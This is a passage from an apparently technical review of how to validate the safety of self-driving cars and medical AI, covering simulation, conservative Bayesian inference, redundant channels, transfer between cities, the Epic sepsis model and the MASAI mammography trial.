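The extra simulated runs helped mainly because the rate happened to move closer to 3.4%. If it had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the runs would have raised the probability only from 83% to 84%, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road runs. The amount of field data therefore limits how well anyone can validate the simulator. A developer who keeps adjusting the simulator until it matches those 500 runs needs new road runs to check it, for the same reason that a team can't verify a detector on its training images.

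Zhao and colleagues then run the improved simulator 50,000 times and get a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98%. That interval covers only the simulator's rate. With an allowed difference of 2 percentage points between simulator and road, the rate on the road could still be anywhere from below 1% to nearly 5%.

The approach doesn't work for rare failures. If a car fails once in a million scenarios, 500 road runs will almost certainly contain no failures, so a simulator in which the car never fails will match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues recognise this and conclude that a mismatch is good evidence against the simulator or the road sample, but that a match can't prove the simulator faithful. Trust in the simulator also has to come from the quality of its physical models and how well it was developed.

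### When to stop testing scenarios

Under ISO 21448, a road test can stop once the car has covered the minimum failure-free distance, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). The developer must also argue that the route covers the relevant hazards.

Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario testing has no equivalent. Developers often stop when they have covered every type of scenario on a list, but the list depends on arbitrary choices, such as whether to divide speeds into bands of 5 or 10 miles per hour. Full coverage also leaves the remaining risk unknown. Suppose a list has 1,000 types of scenario and the car passes one test of each. If one type makes up a fifth of all driving and the car fails in half of that type's variants, the single test had an even chance of missing the problem, even though the car will fail in 10% of the scenarios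 it meets.

They propose measuring the probability of failure per scenario, which is

$$\theta=\sum_i f_i\,\theta_i$$

where $f_i$ is the share of type $i$ among the scenarios the car meets on the road and $\theta_i$ is its failure probability in that type. A developer could then stop when a confidence bound on $\theta$ falls below an agreed limit. To calculate $\theta_i$, the developer has to draw the variants within each type at their natural frequencies or correct for the difference with weights, as in importance sampling. The shares $f_i$ come from field data, and they change as cities build roads or dig them up.

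Zhao and colleagues also question whether choosing scenarios deliberately always makes a car safer than random driving does. They compare the two approaches for a car with a single fault, which the developer repairs perfectly once a test reveals it. Suppose there are 100 types of scenario, the developer can run 10,000 tests, and the fault causes a failure in 1% of the runs of one type. The developer either runs 100 tests of each type or draws all the tests at random, in proportion to how often each type occurs on the road.

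| Share of driving in the faulty type | Chance that equal testing misses the fault | Chance that random testing misses it | Failure probability removed by the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 99% | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 5 | 37% | practically zero | 1 in 500 |

Equal testing is better than random testing when the faulty type makes up less than a hundredth of driving, and worse when it makes up more. Random testing tends to find the faults that cause the most failures, while equal testing finds rare ones that random driving would miss. This comparison treats all failures alike, but a developer might rightly care more about a rare fault that kills people than a common one that causes minor damage.

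A sensible plan is for the developer to search for faults using deliberately difficult scenarios, fix the ones found, and then estimate the remaining risk from a fresh random sample.

### Where simulation can be the main evidence

Some requirements specify how the car must respond once a danger arises. For example, the car might be required to avoid a collision in 99% of cases when another vehicle runs a red light and has been in plain view for two seconds. Field results are a poor test of this. The ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler included only a dozen or so in which someone ran a red light, and staging such events at full speed on a track is dangerous and slow. A simulator can run thousands of versions and show at which speeds and distances the car begins to fail. Because the requirement already specifies the danger, the developer doesn't need to know how often people run red lights.

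Simulation can provide most of the evidence here because the parts that matter are the easiest to simulate accurately. The simulation can run the real driving software, engineers understand how cars brake and turn, and a simple sensor model is enough for a vehicle in plain view. Paired runs on a track, at speeds low enough to be safe, can check the rest.

The same reasoning applies to requirements about the car's own faults, such as stopping safely when a sensor fails mid-turn. A developer can simulate that fault at thousands of different moments, most of which a fleet might never experience. It also applies to the requirement that a new software version be no worse than the old one in a fixed set of scenarios. Both versions run in the same simulator, so some of its errors cancel out, but only if its runs are more repeatable than the golf-cart team's.

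Simulation can't be the main evidence that a system meets a limit on deaths per mile, because some deaths will come from dangers nobody has put into the simulator. For that requirement, it can at most raise an assessor's confidence before the field test. Simulation is also weak evidence that a system meets a requirement to detect pedestrians in fog, because the result depends on how well someone has modelled fog.

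Waymo's school-bus requirement falls between these cases. Simulation could show whether the car stops, and stays stopped, once its software has recognised a bus with flashing lights. Waymo would need real cameras and a real bus to find out whether the software recognises a bus with one broken lamp at dusk.

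## Combining field results with other evidence and carrying them to a new version or city

Simulation, track tests and design reviews can give an assessor some confidence in a car before it has driven far on public roads. Bayesian inference combines this prior confidence with field results, which can shorten a field test considerably if the assessor can justify that confidence. It can also help the assessor decide how much weight to give earlier field results when the software or the city changes.

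### Updating a belief with test results

Suppose a pedestrian detector is either good, missing 1 pedestrian in 100,000, or bad, missing 1 in 10,000, and an assessor considers the two equally likely. The detector then handles 30,000 pedestrians without a miss. A good detector has a 74% chance of doing this and a bad one a 5% chance. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of the observed result, then rescales the two products so that they add up to 1. The probability that the detector is good becomes

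$$\frac{0.5\times0.74}{0.5\times0.74+0.5\times0.05}\approx0.94$$

An assessor who had started with only 10% confidence in the detector would end at about 62% after the same test.

A real detector could have any miss rate, so a full calculation needs a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that assessors tend to choose a distribution because it looks plausible or makes the mathematics easy, which adds assumptions they can't justify. These assumptions do little harm when a test produces plenty of failures, but the conclusion can depend heavily on them when it produces none.

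### Conservative Bayesian inference

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the death rate is below this target". Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the developer's target, $\theta$ the prior confidence that the car meets it, and $p$ the limit in the requirement, which is higher than the target. If the car drives $n$ miles without a death, the least favourable prior has only two possibilities. With probability $\theta$ the car is exactly at the target, because among cars that meet it, this one is the least likely to have a clean record. Otherwise it is just above the limit, because among cars that fail the requirement, this one is the most likely to have a clean record. According to the theorem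 by Zhao and colleagues, the confidence that the car meets the requirement is then at least

$$C=\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

For small rates, the number of miles needed is therefore about

$$n\approx\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{C(1-\theta)}{(1-C)\,\theta}$$

If the limit is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the target is a hundredth of that, the two differ by $1.079\times10^{-8}$ deaths per mile. For confidence to rise from 90% before the test to 95% after it, the logarithm is $\ln(19/9)$, or 0.747. Dividing this by the difference gives 69 million miles.

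| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is no worse than them |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

RAND's method, which uses no prior confidence, needs 275 million miles, about as many as the Bayesian method needs with a prior confidence of 50%. Unlike RAND's 95%, the Bayesian 95% is the probability that this car meets the limit.

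The reduction in test miles comes entirely from the prior. With 90% prior confidence, the 69 million miles only raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, and an assessor who began at 95% would need no road test. Lowering the prior from 90% to 80% more than doubles the miles required.

The method also can't support a claim stronger than the developer's target. An assessor who began with this belief can't conclude that the car is more than 100 times safer than human drivers, however far it drives without a death. Claims close to the target can also take more miles to support than they would with RAND's method. By the formula, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs more miles for any claim above about 75 times safer.

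Zhao and colleagues point out that the least favourable prior depends on the claim being assessed. Suppose the assessor with 90% prior confidence has seen one million clean miles and wants the expected death rate. The two-point prior above gives about 0.12 deaths per 100 million miles. But the worst prior for this question includes a 10% chance that the car kills someone about once every million miles, which a million clean miles can't rule out. It gives an expected rate of 3.9 per 100 million, about 33 times higher. An assessor who assumed the first prior was always cautious and reused it here would be far too optimistic.

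### What could justify 90% confidence

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the figure on the history of similar systems. An assessor would estimate what share of systems that passed the same kind of checks turned out to meet their targets, then lower that share somewhat because the data may be poor. They also suggest relying on a simple safety system that doesn't use machine learning, since engineers can verify it by established methods. A long simulated run without failures would add support.

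The historical argument is hardly usable for a car that is meant to be 100 times safer than human drivers, because showing by driving that even one earlier system had met that target would take about 27 billion clean miles. The record of the best-documented fleet, Waymo's, is also weak evidence that the target can be met. Waymo has had at least one fatal crash in 271 million driverless miles, and a fleet with a hundredth of the national death rate would have only about a 3% chance of any fatal crash over that distance. A simple safety system can't provide all the missing confidence either, because some fatal crashes begin with another driver's mistake and leave the car little room to respond.

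Salako and Muhammad recommend formal methods for turning expert judgement into a probability. An interviewer might describe possible successes and failures and ask the experts how surprised they would be by each, given the evidence so far. In their NUREG-1150 risk assessments, American nuclear regulators used formal elicitation for quantities that nobody could measure well. Such interviews make the reasoning behind a figure easier to check, but they can't establish that 90% is right. If 80% is also defensible, the assessor should also report the longer test it would require.

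Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to build the prior from tests of the learned component. They estimate how often a classifier goes wrong when its input changes slightly, then weight each estimate by how often that kind of input occurs in operation. This gives the probability of misclassification for a random input. The developer needs field data to estimate the input frequencies, and if those data come from the road test that the assessor will use to update the prior, the assessor risks counting the same evidence twice.

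The method is more practical for less demanding requirements. An assessor who is already 90% confident that a detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 100,000 needs about 8,300 pedestrians without a miss, instead of 30,000, to show that it misses at most 1 in 10,000. A developer could realistically gather the evidence for that prior, because a few hundred thousand labelled pedestrians are enough to test whether an earlier detector of the same design missed at most 1 in 100,000.

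### After a failure

A single death can undo the whole advantage of a strong prior. Zhao and colleagues extend their theorem to tests with failures. Their example assumes that no car's death rate can be below one per quadrillion ($10^{15}$) miles, because a tyre or an engine may always fail. Under these assumptions, an assessor who planned for 69 million miles without a death needs about 1.56 billion miles in total if one person dies, compared with 435 million for an ordinary test that allows one death.

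The requirement rises so steeply because "at least 100 times safer" includes cars that practically never kill anyone. If a safe car would be that safe, a death is strong evidence that the car is unsafe. The total therefore depends on the assumed floor for the death rate, which is one death in a quadrillion miles. With a floor of one in a trillion, the total falls to about 920 million miles. Nobody can measure the difference between these floors, so an assessor who relies on a strong prior should decide beforehand what to do if someone dies. Zhao and colleagues also note that a redesign after a death could make the earlier miles obsolete.

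#### Unrecorded failure types

The type of failure can matter as much as the number. Suppose an assessor thinks a safety monitor is equally likely to be good or bad. A good monitor fails once in a million decisions, and only by braking needlessly. A bad one fails twice in 10,000 decisions, and half of its failures are missed dangers. If a log shows one failure in 50,000 decisions, the count alone makes the monitor about 100 times more likely to be good than bad. But if the log also records that the failure was a missed danger, the monitor must be bad.

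Salako and Muhammad examined this problem with partial beliefs. Their assessor is 90% confident that the monitor meets a very strict target and requires 95% confidence that it meets a looser limit. With no failures, it makes no difference whether the log can record failure types. After one failure, the results differ enormously:

- An assessor who doesn't know the type can regain 95% confidence after a finite number of further correct decisions.
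- An assessor who knows the type, and has assumed a minimum rate for each type, may need about a thousand times as many.
- An assessor who knows the type but has assumed a minimum only for the total can never regain it.

In the last case, the assessor has left open the possibility that a good monitor never makes this type of mistake, so one such mistake reduces the worst-case confidence to zero. Few real assessors would hold such an extreme belief, but the case shows that missing detail can make a supposedly cautious calculation too optimistic. If the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination and using the lowest confidence. For two failures, the combinations are two misses, two needless interventions, or one of each. It is simpler to record the type of every failure.

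### When a long clean run lowers confidence

The formulas above assume that each mile or decision is an independent trial. Salako and Zhao (2022) drop that assumption in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. The two unknowns in their model are the overall chance of failure and the chance of failure immediately after another failure. If the second is higher than the first, failures cluster, with long runs without failure between clusters.

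In one of their examples, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 trials and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. The table adds an invented 5% chance that the system both fails more often than that and has failures so clustered that a test that starts without a failure will never contain one.

| Trials without a failure | Confidence if trials are certainly independent | Confidence with 5% doubt |
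|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 40,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |

With the doubt included, confidence rises at first because the clean run rules out an ordinary bad system. It then falls because even a good system would be unlikely to run so long without failing. A system that fails once in 100,000 trials has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 without a failure. At that point, a problem with the test is the more likely explanation. Salako and Zhao mention that the test cases may be unusually easy, or that the program that judges the results may be missing failures.

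Confidence falls partly because the cautious prior places every good system exactly at the target. If some good systems might be much better than the target, a long clean run would be less suspicious. Salako and Zhao show this for a nuclear protection system simple enough that it may contain no faults. If an assessor is 70% confident that it has none and has the same 5% doubt about clustering, confidence levels off at about 93% instead of falling. Salako and Zhao don't think anyone can expect driving software to be free of faults.

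A few isolated failures can leave the assessor more confident than a perfect record would, because they show that the test can reveal failures and that failures don't all come in clusters. If the log is surprisingly clean, the assessor should therefore check that the test conditions were hard enough, and could insert some known failures to see whether the reviewers notice them.

### Splitting a requirement between redundant channels

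A developer may avoid testing for a very low failure rate by building two channels, such as two separate detection systems, so that the car is in danger only if both fail at once. Dong and colleagues use fault trees to divide a target for the whole system in this way. A fault tree traces a hazard back to the component failures that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of independent failures that must occur together and adds the probabilities of failures that could each cause the hazard alone, which is a good approximation when those probabilities are small.

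Suppose each channel fails in one hour out of 10,000. If the channels are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. To demonstrate each channel's rate at 95% confidence, the developer needs about 30,000 hours without a failure, but demonstrating the joint rate directly would take about 300 million. This saving disappears if even a small share of the failures have a common cause.

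| Share of each channel's failures that also affect the other | Both channels fail about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 100 million hours |
| 0.1% | 9 million hours |
| 1% | 1 million hours |
| 10% | 100,000 hours |

If 1% of failures are shared, the joint failure rate is about a hundred times worse than the developer calculated. This would be hard to detect in a test, because the developer would have to see about 300 failures of one channel, none of them shared, to show at 95% confidence that the share is below 1%. At one failure in 10,000 hours, that takes three million hours. To show that shared failures are no more frequent than one in 100 million hours, the developer would again need 300 million hours of testing.

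The evidence on learned components suggests that shared failures are often far more common than 1%. Suppose two networks each fail on 1 image in 10,000, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.6, which Gottschalk and colleagues measured between their most dissimilar networks. They would then fail together on about 6 images in 100,000. The second network would prevent only about 40% of the first network's failures, whereas it would prevent nearly all of them if the errors were independent. Conventional software has a similar problem, as Knight and Leveson showed with 27 versions of one program.

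Those networks all worked from images. A camera and a radar should fail together less often because they detect objects in different ways, and low sun doesn't blind a radar. But if both pass their data to the same learned model, an error in that model can make both fail at once. A developer who claims that the two fail independently should record both on the same drives and count how often they fail together, especially in bad weather.

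Redundancy can also increase needless braking. If either channel can make the car brake, the car misses a pedestrian only when both channels do, but it brakes needlessly whenever either one gives a false alarm. Two independent channels with the same false-alarm rate cause nearly twice as much needless braking as one.

### New software and new cities

An assessor who has accepted one version of a car's software soon has to judge the next. In Zhao and colleagues' method, the assessor states a confidence $\varphi$ that the new version's death rate is no higher than the old one's. This lets the assessor use the old record, which holds a lot of evidence, without assuming that the update did no harm. The same calculation works for an unchanged car in a new city.

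If the old version drove $n_A$ miles without a death and the new one drives $n_B$, the lowest confidence in the new version is approximately

$$C=\frac{G}{G+(1-\theta)(1-p)^{n_A+n_B}+(1-\varphi)(1-p)^{n_B}}$$

where $G=(\theta+\varphi-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B}$. The three terms in the denominator stand for three possibilities: both versions meet the target, both are just above the limit, or the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is just above the limit. The formula applies when $\theta+\varphi$ is greater than 1.

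Suppose the assessor had 90% prior confidence in the old version, which then drove 69 million miles without a death.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 95% | 72 million |
| 90% | 117 million |
| 80% | 177 million |

For 80%, Zhao and colleagues give a rounder figure of about 170 million miles, read from their graph. Either figure looks absurd. A car with no record needs 69 million miles, but this one needs more than twice as many, even though it is probably at least as safe as its predecessor, which had a clean record.

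The paradox arises because the assessor has stated less about the new version than about the old one. The figure of 69 million miles depends on 90% confidence that the car itself meets the strict target. For the new version, the assessor has given only a comparison with the old one. In the least favourable case, the two beliefs together leave 70% confidence that the new version meets the target. If the original reasons for the 90% still apply, for instance because nobody has changed the safety system, the assessor should say so and can start a new assessment, which needs 69 million miles. By the formula, this needs fewer miles than relying on the comparison whenever confidence in the comparison is below about 95%.

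The old miles also don't help rule out the third possibility, that the old version was nearly perfect and the update ruined it. In that case, the assessor would still see a clean record before the update. More driving with the old version makes this explanation relatively more likely. With 80% confidence in the comparison, no amount of earlier driving brings the new requirement below about 160 million miles.

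So the result depends mostly on whether anyone can justify the 99% figure. A developer can run both versions through the same simulated scenarios, but this tests only the dangers someone has included. A history of successful updates helps less than it seems, because nobody can measure whether each update raised or lowered the death rate. The 99% figure may be reasonable for a small change to one component, but it would need much stronger evidence for a retrained driving model.

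Even at 99%, the required mileage makes frequent updates difficult. Judging by its published totals, Waymo's fleet drove about 100 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026, so 19 million miles would take it about five weeks. A developer with a fleet that size who updated the software every month would have to release each new version before it had finished testing the previous one.

### Releasing a car in stages

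A developer can limit the possible harm by starting with a few cars and adding more as those run without failures. Salako and Muhammad describe a version of this called confidence bootstrapping, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini. At each stage, the assessor calculates the lowest justified probability that the cars will complete a limited period without a failure. Limiting the period keeps the early risk small, and each period without a failure supports a longer one.

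Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst-case probability that a system will operate without failure in the future. The figures below come from applying their result to an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets its target. The figures leave out the tiny risk of failure from a car that does meet the target, which is reasonable for stages of up to a few million miles.

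| Length of the next stage | Lowest probability that it passes without a death |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the clean miles so far | 99.6% |
| As long as the clean miles so far | 97.4% |
| Ten times the clean miles so far | 92.7% |

Small steps are much safer than large ones, which supports the usual practice of gradual expansion. The first stage is the weak point because there are no clean miles yet. The guaranteed probability is then only 90%, however short the stage, because the assessor has not said how dangerous the car might be if it misses the target. A supervised trial can fill this gap if the human drivers intervene in time and someone works out what would have happened without them.

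These figures hold only while the software and the conditions stay the same, and developers often change both between stages. Staged release still reduces the number of people exposed to an unknown fault, even when the miles driven in earlier stages provide little evidence about the next one.

### How well results transfer between cities

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the comparison method to an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They avoid the weakness behind the paradox by giving the assessor prior confidence in the car under both sets of conditions. In their invented example, the assessor starts with 80% confidence in the car for each season and 90% confidence that it does no worse in summer, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

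The paper reports that 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones, and that the benefit levels off. It also reports that, after 200 clean summer scenarios, adding the winter record raises confidence from 84% to 90%. These results are hard to reconcile, because by the single-environment formula a rise that large would take about 550 clean summer scenarios. The paper is short and omits the proof, so the number of summer scenarios it says winter ones can replace is best treated as an illustration. An assessor would also need to know that the scenarios counted as difficult are the ones in which this car fails, since summer has less rain but may have more cyclists.

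Driving models can get much worse in a new place. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that a model trained only on recordings from Boston had a collision rate of 0.01% there and between 0.10% and 0.51% in three districts of Singapore. Letting the model adapt during the test reduced the Singapore rates to between 0.06% and 0.47%. The test used recorded data, and the move to Singapore is harder than most because traffic there drives on the left. Even so, a tenfold to fiftyfold increase would make it untenable to assume that the new city is "no worse".

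Performance in a new city can drop less for other tasks. *Ozone* (2026) trained a model to predict crash risk from traffic data in two cities and tested it on a third. It scored 0.79, compared with 0.86 within a city, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But that model only ranks situations by risk and doesn't drive a vehicle.

The best evidence for a real fleet comes from a study of insurance pricing. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) examines how an insurer should price coverage for driverless cars in a city where they have never operated. It uses data on 648 crashes that Waymo reported in four urban areas between June 2025 and April 2026.

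| Urban area | Crashes | Estimated miles | Crashes per million miles | After blending with the other cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 million | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 million | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 million | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 million | 10.2 | 6.1 |

The last column uses a standard insurance method that averages a city's own rate with the overall rate of 5.6, giving the city's rate more weight the more miles it has. Jang's weights imply that a city needs about 56 million miles before its own rate counts for half of the average.

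The cities' crash rates vary by a factor of 3.5, but part of this variation may come from the mileage estimates. Jang divided recent miles between the cities according to their shares of all Waymo's miles up to the end of 2025. Austin's total then roughly doubled in six months, from about 11 million miles to 21 million, so Austin probably had a larger share of recent miles, and a lower crash rate, than Jang estimated.

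Jang also made forecasts for three cities, treating each as if it had no driverless record.

| City | Forecast crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |

The upper end of the interval for Miami is about 250 times the lower end, so the forecast is of very little use in judging whether the cars would be safe there. The central forecasts are also suspiciously low, since all three are less than half the rate in Phoenix, the best of the four existing cities. They appear to leave out the effect of the software version that did most of the driving. In Jang's model, that version has about six times the crash rate of an average one, and including its effect would bring the forecast for Denver close to the overall rate.

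Jang hoped to improve the forecasts by measuring how similar cities are in their roads, population and crash history. By this measure, Boston resembles San Francisco, and Denver resembles Austin and Phoenix. Jang left out each of the four existing cities in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Allowing for differences between cities worked far better than assuming a single rate for all, but the similarity measure did not improve the predictions further. Simulations suggested that it would take about twelve cities to detect a benefit reliably, even if similar cities do have similar crash rates.

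Moving to a new city usually means changing the software too. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes the usual practice as collecting examples of human driving in the new city and retraining the model on them. The retrained car therefore differs from the one with the clean record, so an assessor can count the old miles only if confident that the retrained car performs no worse in the new city than the old car did in the old one.

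## Field evidence for medical AI and language models

When a hospital installs software tested elsewhere, the test results may not hold for its own patients, just as a self-driving fleet's record in one city may not hold in another. Medical field tests count patients instead of miles, and whether an alert was correct can depend on what a doctor did after seeing it. Language models add another difficulty because users adapt to the system and some try to make it fail.

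### A sepsis model in a new hospital

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic, which supplies record systems to many American hospitals, built a model that updates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

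*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The test measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The measured AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

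The published totals give these counts for alerts at a score of 6 or more:

| | Stays with sepsis | Stays without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of the others, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Most of the correct alerts added little because doctors were already treating the patient. In only 183 stays, or one in 38 of those with an alert, the model identified a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

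The two AUC figures differ largely because they rest on different ground truth. Epic took its cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but didn't use the clinically meaningful definition. A requirement to detect a given share of sepsis cases must therefore define sepsis and specify how early the alert must come.

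Michigan's result doesn't show how the model performs elsewhere. Scores in published external validations range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had retrained the model.

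| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time the results were close to the developer's figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version did better than the old one at every site. But a hospital can't simply copy another's settings. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer.

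The last row of the table covers patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against relying on scores that early. Including these patients lowers the share of cases caught at the Michigan threshold from 60% to about 42%.

The unit of counting matters as much here as it does for a car's safety monitor. The 60% figure comes from counting each patient once. If every 15-minute score counts as a separate prediction of sepsis within the next four hours, the share caught at Michigan falls to 25%. Staff would then have to check 69 alerts to find one true case, compared with about 8 to find a patient who develops sepsis at some point during the stay. A hospital that wants a nurse to go to the bedside at each alert needs the four-hour figures, while one that only wants a list of patients to watch can use the per-patient figures.

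### How clinicians' reactions alter the result

Alerts can change the ground truth once doctors see them. The four health systems counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, and the patient's organ function got worse. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and the antibiotics. The patient then meets more of the definition, so the alert looks correct partly because it occurred. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the measured accuracy.

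The bias can also go the other way. If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents organ damage, the patient never meets the definition of the condition, and the alert counts as a false alarm even though it was useful. And if neither the model nor the doctors notice a case, nobody orders the tests, so it isn't counted as a miss.

Wong and colleagues give two reasons to think the effect was small. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old one. Both reasons are reasonable, but rates could also stay steady because two opposite effects cancelled out, and the old alerts may have influenced the earlier rates too. Running both versions silently would have avoided most of the problem, but the hospitals couldn't do that because they relied on the alerts for patient care.

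These figures don't show whether the alerts save lives. To find out, researchers need to know what would have happened to similar patients without the alerts.

### What a randomized trial adds

A randomized trial provides that comparison. Researchers randomly choose who receives the AI-supported service, so the two groups differ only by chance in age, health and other characteristics, including unmeasured ones. Both groups also use the same clinics over the same period. The comparison therefore doesn't need the corrections that a human benchmark for driverless cars needs.

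The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI support in breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to either standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

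Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published their final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main outcome was interval cancer, a breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
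| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided beforehand that the AI group's interval cancer rate could be at most 20% higher than the other group's. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial showed that AI-supported reading was no worse by that standard. With a limit of 15%, it would not have shown this. The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1 and the rates correspond to only about 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the other.

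The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from cancers found at screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives detection rates of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, or roughly 75 more cancers in the AI group, while that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because participants were assigned at random, the two groups should have started with similar numbers of cancers. Many of the extra cancers might therefore not have caused symptoms for more than two years, if ever. The paper's expert panel leans towards a real benefit, since most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Comparing deaths in the two groups would settle the question, but that will take many more years.

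The workload benefit is clearer. Radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do, so the result would be useful even if both groups had the same interval cancer rate.

Late outcomes also mean that a trial's results may apply to an older version of the software. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women could report how many cancers screening had found, but a missed cancer becomes known only when it causes symptoms or is found at a later examination. The final results appeared more than three years after the last woman joined, and by then the software had been updated. MASAI used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at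 about 45%. This suggests that the update would not make the software much better at finding the cancers that screening misses. The comparison can't show how radiologists would work with the new scores.

Prospective trials of medical AI devices are rare, especially ones that measure patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. The search could have missed trials that don't name the product, but hardly enough to make such trials common.

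### The FDA's position in 2026

In September 2025 the FDA invited comments on practical ways to measure the real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices and to detect changes over time, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The FDA has not yet set new rules for measuring this performance, and its *Request For Public Comment* carries a notice that the document is neither draft nor final guidance.

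The FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper in August on devices that use generative AI, which can produce different outputs from similar inputs. The paper compares evaluating these devices to training and licensing doctors. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of knowledge, safety and communication, and the developer would then confirm its performance under clinical conditions. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the evidence for this second step could range from past patient data or silent running to a randomized trial.

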